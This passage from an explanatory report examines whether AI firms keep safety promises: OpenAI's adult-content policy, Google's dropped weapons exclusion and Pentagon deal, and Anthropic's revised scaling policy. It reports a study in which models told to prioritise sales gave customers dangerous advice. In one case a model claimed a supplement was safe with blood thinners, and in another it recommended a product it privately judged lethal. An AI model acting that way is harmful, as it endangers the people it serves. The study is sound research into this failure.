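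OpenAI's position on adult content has changed more clearly. In 2020 its staff became concerned about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create AI companions, because some users were becoming dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Other employees argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

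In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, on the grounds that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". In January 2026 the company added the principle of "treating adults like adults" and said it was estimating users' ages in most markets to identify minors. It had not released the feature by September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported repeated delays and no launch date. OpenAI may have held back out of caution, which would count as restraint, or only because it could not reliably keep minors out.

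### Models told to put sales first

Businesses that build products on AI models can instruct those models to put growth ahead of users, though OpenAI did not give GPT-4o such an instruction. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026), who work at the research company Prolific, tested the effects of such instructions. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and commerce, each with a catalogue in which the products with higher profit margins were also more likely to harm the customer. In one healthcare conversation, someone taking blood thinners asked whether a supplement was safe.

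They ran every scenario with eight models at five levels of commercial pressure. At the lowest, the model was a neutral assistant. At the highest, its instructions made revenue the only measure of success and forbade warnings that might make a customer hesitate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1, if the model had protected the customer, to 10, if it had fully complied with the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure, and found these rates under the most extreme instructions:

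| Model | Failures in healthcare | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 41% |

Grok told the person on blood thinners that there were no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini recommended a cleaning product after noting in its private reasoning that the mixture could be lethal.

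The "missing red line" in the title refers to the finding that no model became significantly more reluctant as the possible harm grew more serious. Five did significantly worse in the more serious scenarios. However, seriousness varied between scenarios rather than within a single one, so the scenarios' subjects may explain part of this result. Most models failed especially often in medical scenarios.

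The customer in these conversations was a model trying to provoke failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often real shoppers would get dangerous advice. The scenarios were also simulated and only in English, and developers have since released newer models. The paper reports more than 350 catastrophic conversations in one place and 500 in another. Commercial instructions don't explain every failure. Under neutral instructions to put safety first, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a secret trip to Syria, but such failures were rare under those instructions, and the average score was 1.08.

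Claude Opus 4.5 judged its own conversations as well as its competitors', an apparent source of bias. To check for this, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also score 450 conversations from related scenarios. All three judges put the Claude models ahead by similar margins. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude's (correlation 0.84).

The experiment is good evidence that a business can get many AI models to act against its customers' interests with a few lines of instructions. It is much weaker evidence about how AI companies make decisions. A model has no shares or sales targets, and these models were following instructions, whereas the managers who approved HH had to weigh conflicting evidence. The differences between models show that developers can train a model to resist such instructions, but they don't explain why only some developers had done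 so. A model's resistance to sales pressure also reveals little about the commercial pressure on its developer. GPT-5.2 failed in only 2% of cases, yet OpenAI's executives had released it during Altman's December push to catch up with Google, overruling employees who wanted more time to improve it.

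## Google's promise not to build AI for weapons

In June 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It deleted the list in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The old wording is still available, so outsiders can compare what Google promised with what it later did.

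### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google supplied some of the software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone video. Employees objected that the military could use the software to aim drone strikes. More than 4,000 of them signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned (Fortune, 2018).

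Google gave way and announced that it would not renew the Maven contract. About a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published the company's AI principles. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts the contract's value at only a few million dollars. The contract expired in March 2019, and Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, took over the work.

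The principles, which Google reprinted in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), began with seven aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. Four exclusions followed. Google would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, the benefits had to substantially outweigh it);
- weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them;
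- surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

Staff had asked Google to promise more than it did. On the day he published the principles, Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, called the promise vague. It isn't obvious that it would have ruled out Maven. Software that recognises objects in drone video doesn't itself injure anyone, and a rescue team could use it to look for flood survivors. Whether it directly helps to injure people depends on how the military uses the results.

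Google also warned that the list of exclusions "may evolve". It said that in judging a potentially harmful use it would consider, among other factors, whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom ones. Eight years later this distinction became central to Google's defence of its military work.

The promise cost Google potential revenue at first. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google's main AI laboratory in 2026, says the principles led the company to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2018. Google might not have won that contract, so the loss can't be calculated, but it was potentially far larger than the value of Maven.

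### The return to military work

In 2021 Google decided to compete for the Pentagon's next cloud contract. The director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, said that Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed" by the Maven protest, and suggested that they were better prepared this time (Fortune, 2021). In December 2022 Google won a share of the $9 billion contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The 2018 promise covered only particular applications of AI, so selling cloud services to the military didn't break it.

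On 4 February 2025 Google removed the section headed "Applications we will not pursue". Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gave the further reason that since 2018 AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use every day. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

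Both versions of Google's principles require a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks. But in 2025 Google removed its list of projects it would refuse however large the expected benefits, which included building weapons. Reviewers can now approve a weapons project if they judge the benefits large enough, and that is the kind of judgement most open to bias when the project is profitable.

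Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, reports that Hassabis told staff the principles "haven't changed". The weighing test is roughly the same, but the exclusions have plainly changed. Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and that a promise to weigh each case as it comes doesn't prevent them from doing so.

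So Google overrode this commitment by rewriting it. It weakened the promise while it was seeking more defence work, as one would expect if commercial pressure were responsible. However, the old exclusions would have allowed the business that directly followed. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that runs on Gemini, and in March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. The public record doesn't show whether Google wanted room for later contracts or Hassabis sincerely changed his mind about what democracies need from AI companies.

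### The 2026 agreement

Google signed the classified agreement on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That day, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Four days later, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with such agreements (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

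Google has not published its Pentagon contract, so outsiders know the terms mainly from a report by The Information, which The Decoder summarises in *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Both sides state that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". But the agreement gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

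Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the "should not" wording has no legal force, so the military would not break the contract by ignoring it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person's decision between choosing a target and firing at it.

The word "lawful" also leaves room for some kinds of surveillance. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, cites legal experts who say that American agencies can buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system analyse it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Of the exclusions Google deleted, the one on surveillance would have mattered most here. The old rule on weapons might well have allowed the agreement, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people. The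 old rule on surveillance referred to international norms, which can be stricter than American law, so it would have given Google a reason to insist on a binding limit.

OpenAI, which had signed its own agreement in February, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thinks Google's terms are more permissive, but warns that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and that other clauses could undermine its assurances.

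### Why staff thought the limits were unenforceable

The employees' main argument was that Google can't see what people ask Gemini on the military's classified networks or what they do with the answers. Those networks have no connection to the public internet or to Google's ordinary systems.

If an officer used Gemini to draw up a list of targets and nobody checked it properly, Google couldn't rely on the usual safeguards of monitoring, contract law and the model's own refusals. Google wouldn't see the request. If someone told the company, it couldn't veto the operation and, on Bullock's reading, couldn't claim a breach of contract either. If Gemini refused the request, the government could ask Google to loosen the filter.

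In the Azure case, sources told newspaper reporters about the misuse, and Microsoft could then switch the services off. But an intelligence officer who described a classified use of Gemini to a reporter would risk prison, and Google has reportedly given up the right to intervene.

For this reason the letter called for a ban on all classified work. Otherwise, the employees wrote, harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (*Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, News India Times, reprinted from the Washington Post). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, told Bloomberg that management had mainly responded by encouraging staff to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts.

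A total ban would also have excluded harmless and useful work, such as defending military networks against hackers. Turner thought such a ban drew the line in the wrong place but was better than no line. In March he wrote a 25-page alternative that would have barred autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people not under specific suspicion, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body under Google's chief scientist would have advised on contracts, with auditors who respected military secrecy. If executives overruled the body, all of Google's AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report.

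Turner says that Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, and that they never told him what they thought of it. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away.

### The case for working with the military

Google's public defence was that it had sold the Pentagon what it sells everyone else. A spokesperson told Reuters that giving the military API access to its commercial models, on "industry-standard" terms, was a "responsible approach to supporting national security" (Engadget, *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, 2026). An API is a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Turner calls this defence misleading because people usually assume the provider can see and screen those requests. He guesses that the military runs Gemini on servers inside its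 own secure network, where Google can't see or screen them.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "staying engaged with governments", on national security and other matters, would let democracies share in the benefits of "responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

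Someone could reasonably think that the 2018 promise was a mistake and that Google was right to drop it. Armies protect people as well as kill them, and a better model might help one intercept missiles or notice that a supposed target is a hospital. If authoritarian states adopt military AI and democracies don't, the balance of power could shift towards unaccountable governments. There is also the question of who should decide how armed forces use AI, since voters choose the government that commands them but don't choose Google's executives. The Pentagon has argued that companies should not dictate how it uses their products in wartime.

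This argument supports military work in general much better than it supports the terms Google accepted. The Pentagon can shoot down missiles without permission for mass surveillance. The argument also relies on the government to keep its own conduct within the law, and a promise to do only what is lawful is less reassuring when the customer is also the main judge of what the law permits. Earlier in April, President Trump had threatened to bomb every bridge and power plant in Iran, which experts told the Washington Post would violate international law.

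It is hard to tell how much profit influenced Google's decision. The value of the April agreement is not public, and military work seems to be a small part of Google's cloud business. Even if Google had won the whole $9 billion cloud contract, that would equal less than 4% of the $240 billion in signed orders that Pichai announced at the company's 2026 cloud conference. But the potential market is much larger, and refusing was also risky. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for insisting on binding limits, which threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies too. Google may have signed partly to win business and partly to avoid punishment. Both motives are commercial, but the second comes from state pressure rather than market pressure.

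### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

The protesters of 2026 were fewer than those of 2018 but more senior. By early May, the April letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number who had opposed Maven, and the signatories included over 20 directors and vice-presidents. Google kept the agreement and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

One difference is that Google had more to lose by refusing military work in 2026 than in 2018. It gave up a contract worth a few million dollars in 2018, but refusing in 2026 would have meant losing access to a growing market, and Google might have become the government's next target. Several competitors had also accepted similar terms, so Google could say that its refusal would not stop the military from getting a capable model. That excuse has some merit, since Palantir continued working on Maven after Google left.

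Employees also found it harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told the magazine that many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. A third of the people who signed the letter asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

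The job market had changed too. Laura Nolan pointed to layoffs across the industry and to companies' hopes that AI could replace some engineers. An employer that is already trying to cut staff worries less about threats to resign.

Turner had concluded in January that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might care about losing a few people it could not replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who in 2018 had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a legal brief backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the signatures from Google employees added to some officials' fears that the company might pull out of military work again. Turner doubts that Dean threatened to leave over Google's own agreement, because he thinks such a threat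 would have won at least one binding term.

Dean left Google by early August, and no public information connects his departure to the agreement. Others explained why they left. Turner resigned, as did a director responsible for Android security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Liguori left in October and told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that she also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military. There is no sign that any of these departures changed the agreement's terms. Star researchers may well have more power over an AI company than 4,000 ordinary employees had in 2018, but that power only matters if several of them are willing to use it before the company signs.

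### Google's internal reviewers

Google also has formal review bodies that could, in principle, stop a project without any protest. In 2023 it carried out more than 500 reviews under its AI principles, over twice as many as the year before. Reviewers examined every generative AI project and paid particular attention to areas including government work and surveillance. In one example Google gives, they weighed the deepfake risk of software that makes realistic pictures of people against its value to small businesses, and allowed it with filters and strict testing.

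By 2025, Google described launch requirements under which executives with expertise in responsible AI examined test results and safeguards before deciding whether to release a product. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current process. A Launch Review forum at DeepMind approves the release of new models. Experts conduct central risk reviews of applications built on those models, and some applications also go to forums for particular kinds of product. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence.

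Everyone Google describes as making these decisions works for the company or sits on its parent's board. The reviews also mostly cover launches, and a new contract for a model already on sale isn't obviously a launch. Microsoft's review process had a similar gap for ordinary cloud storage. Two Google vice-presidents, Richardson and King (2026), wrote in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that the principles also guide "business decisions", so they should cover a contract with the Pentagon. But Google has not explained publicly which body, if any, reviewed the April agreement. The deeper problem, according to Turner, is that reviewers can't compare benefits with risks if the customer won't tell them what it will do with the model.

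### The drone-swarm contest

Google's reviewers seem to have stopped one military project. In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into instructions for the drones. Later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for controlling the drones from "launch to termination". SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* quotes the Pentagon as saying the result would affect the "lethality and effectiveness" of such systems.

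The Pentagon chose Google's proposal to advance in its drone swarm contest, but Google withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it. Bloomberg revealed this in April, in a report that UAS Vision reprinted as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. According to records Bloomberg saw, the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google's official explanation was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models are most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. Several of the Google employees involved were disappointed.

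Perhaps Google draws a principled line between selling general tools and building weapons. It included this distinction among the factors it published with its 2018 principles, and a spokesperson used it again in April, telling Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to existing models stops short of developing custom ones. The timing supports this reading, because Google left the contest more than two months before the staff letter and before most of the public argument over Anthropic. A company that wanted credit for its ethics would also have publicized the decision, and Google didn't. Google was stricter in this case than Anthropic, the company best known for refusing the Pentagon. Anthropic refuses to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, but it entered the same contest and believed its bid respected that limit.

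Some facts don't fit this reading well. The contest was about drone swarms from the beginning, so a company with a firm rule against building weapons would not have entered. Google had such a rule but deleted it in February 2025. If Google still believed in the rule, it had good reason to ask for a binding clause on autonomous weapons in the April agreement, but it accepted an unenforceable one.

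A less flattering possibility is that Google refused because it had little revenue to lose and taking part would have been embarrassing. The whole prize was worth less than 0.05% of its cloud orders, and Google would have shared the contest with OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. The publicity could have been terrible, since the project involved drones and targets and Google's staff had already revolted over drone video. By withdrawing quietly and citing a lack of resources, Google avoided a scandal without criticising the Pentagon.

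But by leaving, Google may have risked more than the prize money. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion in April for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the two organisations running the contest, so a successful entrant might have won far more work later. Some Pentagon officials already distrusted Google for abandoning Maven, and now it was abandoning another drone project. The Pentagon still signed the classified agreement with Google less than 11 weeks later, so the damage was evidently limited, but Google could not have been sure of that in February.

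These two decisions can't show whether Google acted on principle or calculation, because the project closest to a weapon also offered the smaller immediate reward and the worse publicity. A principled company and a calculating one would both have left the contest and sold access to Gemini. They would behave differently if the Pentagon offered Google several billion dollars to build a custom targeting system, but there is no public record of such an offer. The ethics review is good evidence that someone at Google can stop a project that colleagues want to pursue, but weaker evidence about the next project, because the principles no longer exclude weapons.

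## Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause building more powerful models if they became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy has frankly described how the promise put pressure on the company's judgement of its own models.

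### How the original policy worked

The policy dealt with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the American government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models at the time at ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

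Each level required its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals would probably fail to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. It could release the model only if world-class experts tried to get dangerous help from it and failed. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

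For the promise to pause to work, the tests had to give enough warning. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If a model fell just short of that warning level, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be at two-thirds of the danger point.

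If the alarm went off and the safeguards were missing, staff had to stop training and investigate. If the alarm turned out to be too sensitive, they could resume once they had written better tests and updated the policy. Otherwise, they had to wait until the company had defined the next safety level and built the protections it required. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

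In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing, which is plausible, but it relaxed two rules that it had just failed to meet.

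### From rogue states to ordinary rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to ruling out a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. According to a footnote, Anthropic would not count other companies' language models when it measured how much risk its own model added. Even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and in which AI could help to prevent it.

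A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if any leading developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

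An ordinary commercial competitor could now trigger the exception. But the opening summary still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated those words. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise had no exceptions.

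### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends much more to developers than it promises to do itself. If a model could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that such a team could not misuse or steal it. This would probably require security that can resist state-backed hackers. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to share its analysis of the most worrying threats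 with policymakers. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, it promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and tests of the models' behaviour. It does not guarantee that the result will be safe.

Anthropic did keep its existing ASL-3 protections as a unilateral promise. These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, limits on who can bypass the filters, and security controls.

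The new version also added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" and grades itself on. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two goals, neither of which obviously conflicted with selling a product: launching some security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

The second document, a Risk Report, appears every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and in it the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust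 normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the risk relatively small.

Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has also cut so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

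Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has catastrophic risk under control. Anthropic must then match their precautions before continuing. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about.

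| Version | When Anthropic may go ahead without the safeguards it considers necessary | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
| 2024 | Another leading developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall danger and press for regulation |
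| February 2026 | In most cases, unless it has a clear lead or all its close rivals are careful | Publish its reasoning, and get the approval of the board and the Trust if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and some of the changes strengthened it. Version 3.1 made clear that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report at any time and to approve the reviewers. That gives the Trust a power over safety decisions that doesn't depend on electing directors. But the Trust still has only a consulting role when Anthropic rewrites the policy, so it could not have vetoed version 3.0.

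Other changes made the policy less demanding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 8 July guarantees complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made this change because it had grown and some of the information was highly sensitive.

Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated AI research. In April, it had said that a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The July version added that faster research wouldn't count if it only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. This exclusion makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to delay in the two situations above and can make outside review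 compulsory, so the company, which writes the definition, benefits from keeping it narrow.

### Pausing while rivals continue

Anthropic's first main reason for the rewrite was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. On this view, if Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would keep working, the least careful of them would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence over safety research and the law.

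The company added that it could not build some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

The argument assumes that rivals would continue during a pause and that Anthropic makes the industry safer by staying near the front. The first assumption is plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. There is some evidence for the second too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and notes that these frameworks influenced laws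 in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic's models also push its rivals to move faster, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much in its case for the rewrite.

A pause could also influence rivals and governments. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and that it could have spurred others to act. Karnofsky expects that a pause in the present political climate would have made the company look "deluded and over-alarmist". He points out that nine months after Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high, despite paying for a large controlled trial. Without such evidence, a company would find it hard to persuade anyone else to stop.

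His objection is strong against a pause taken while the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't explain why a company should give up the promise for cases where the evidence is clear. Karnofsky agrees that a company might sometimes be right to pause alone, and says he has written a private document about when. He opposes a binding promise because he doubts that anyone could write a good definition of those cases in advance.

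The timing is also a problem for the argument about rivals. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and the 2024 clause would already have let it relax its safeguards if a competitor behaved recklessly. Karnofsky replies that waiting until the last moment would have sent other companies a worse message, and that staff could not work towards two incompatible plans at once. Those are reasonable grounds for changing the policy early, but they mean that Anthropic loosened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, whereas the 2024 clause required a rival to have crossed a threshold or be about to cross one.

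### The incentive not to declare a threshold reached

The second reason is that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its work, possibly for years. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He calls the possible consequences "extremely damaging to the company".

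Here a senior employee describes how Anthropic's interests put pressure on its self-classification, and his account is more credible because it doesn't flatter the company. Karnofsky adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. That is weaker evidence because people are poor judges of their own bias, as the valuation experiment described earlier suggests.

Such pressure does the most damage in borderline cases, and Anthropic says its models are in a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. Slower studies finish after more powerful models have appeared.

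Anthropic's two best-documented decisions in uncertain cases had different outcomes. In May 2025 it introduced the ASL-3 protections although it wasn't sure that its new model needed them. This was cautious, but the company describes the costs as reasonable. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

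Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold and kept only a higher one. The change is less suspicious than it looks, because crossing the lower threshold would not have forced a pause. It would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and the company had already published a report on much the same subject. Models were further from reaching the thresholds with more burdensome requirements, and Anthropic removed the promise to pause before it had to decide whether a model had reached one of them. Its record therefore shows that it will classify a model cautiously when the consequences are manageable, but not what it would have done if caution had meant a pause.

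Anthropic tried to fix this by making the classification matter less. Staff can admit more freely that a model is dangerous if the admission no longer stops their work. That should make the Risk Reports more honest, but Anthropic could also have kept the consequences and let someone with no stake in the result decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky argues that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do this, and that a company would struggle to rebut an unfair review in public without revealing secrets.

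The remedy also leaves a similar incentive in place. Williams and Freund point out that the old escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little to the total risk even when it added a lot. Under version 3.0, the company can still use that argument to justify going ahead with a dangerous model. Approval by the board and the Trust offers some protection against abuse, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer control the assessment they receive.

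### How firm the promise was

Many people had understood the policy as a binding commitment, and some felt betrayed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic seemed not to have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

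Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it did not violate the policy's text. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Habryka argues that the company benefited from this impression because it made working there more acceptable to people who worried about AI, which helped Anthropic recruit and quietened its critics.

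Even so, few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise no matter what. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. He also thinks the company should answer for having adopted it. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break its word, but says he now treats its new commitments as statements of intent.

Williams and Freund changed their minds in the other direction. They first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see the change more favorably largely because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make the company more transparent. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also stress that Anthropic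 did not lower any safeguard already in use.

This defence is right about candour, but it supports the main point against voluntary promises. If well-informed outsiders already doubted that Anthropic would pause, the promise gave the public little protection while earning trust for the company. The defence about existing safeguards is also limited, because the old policy's most important promises concerned models that did not exist yet.

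The new system still depends heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. Williams and Freund note that the company sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. They suggest some firmer promises it could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

### Similar clauses at other companies

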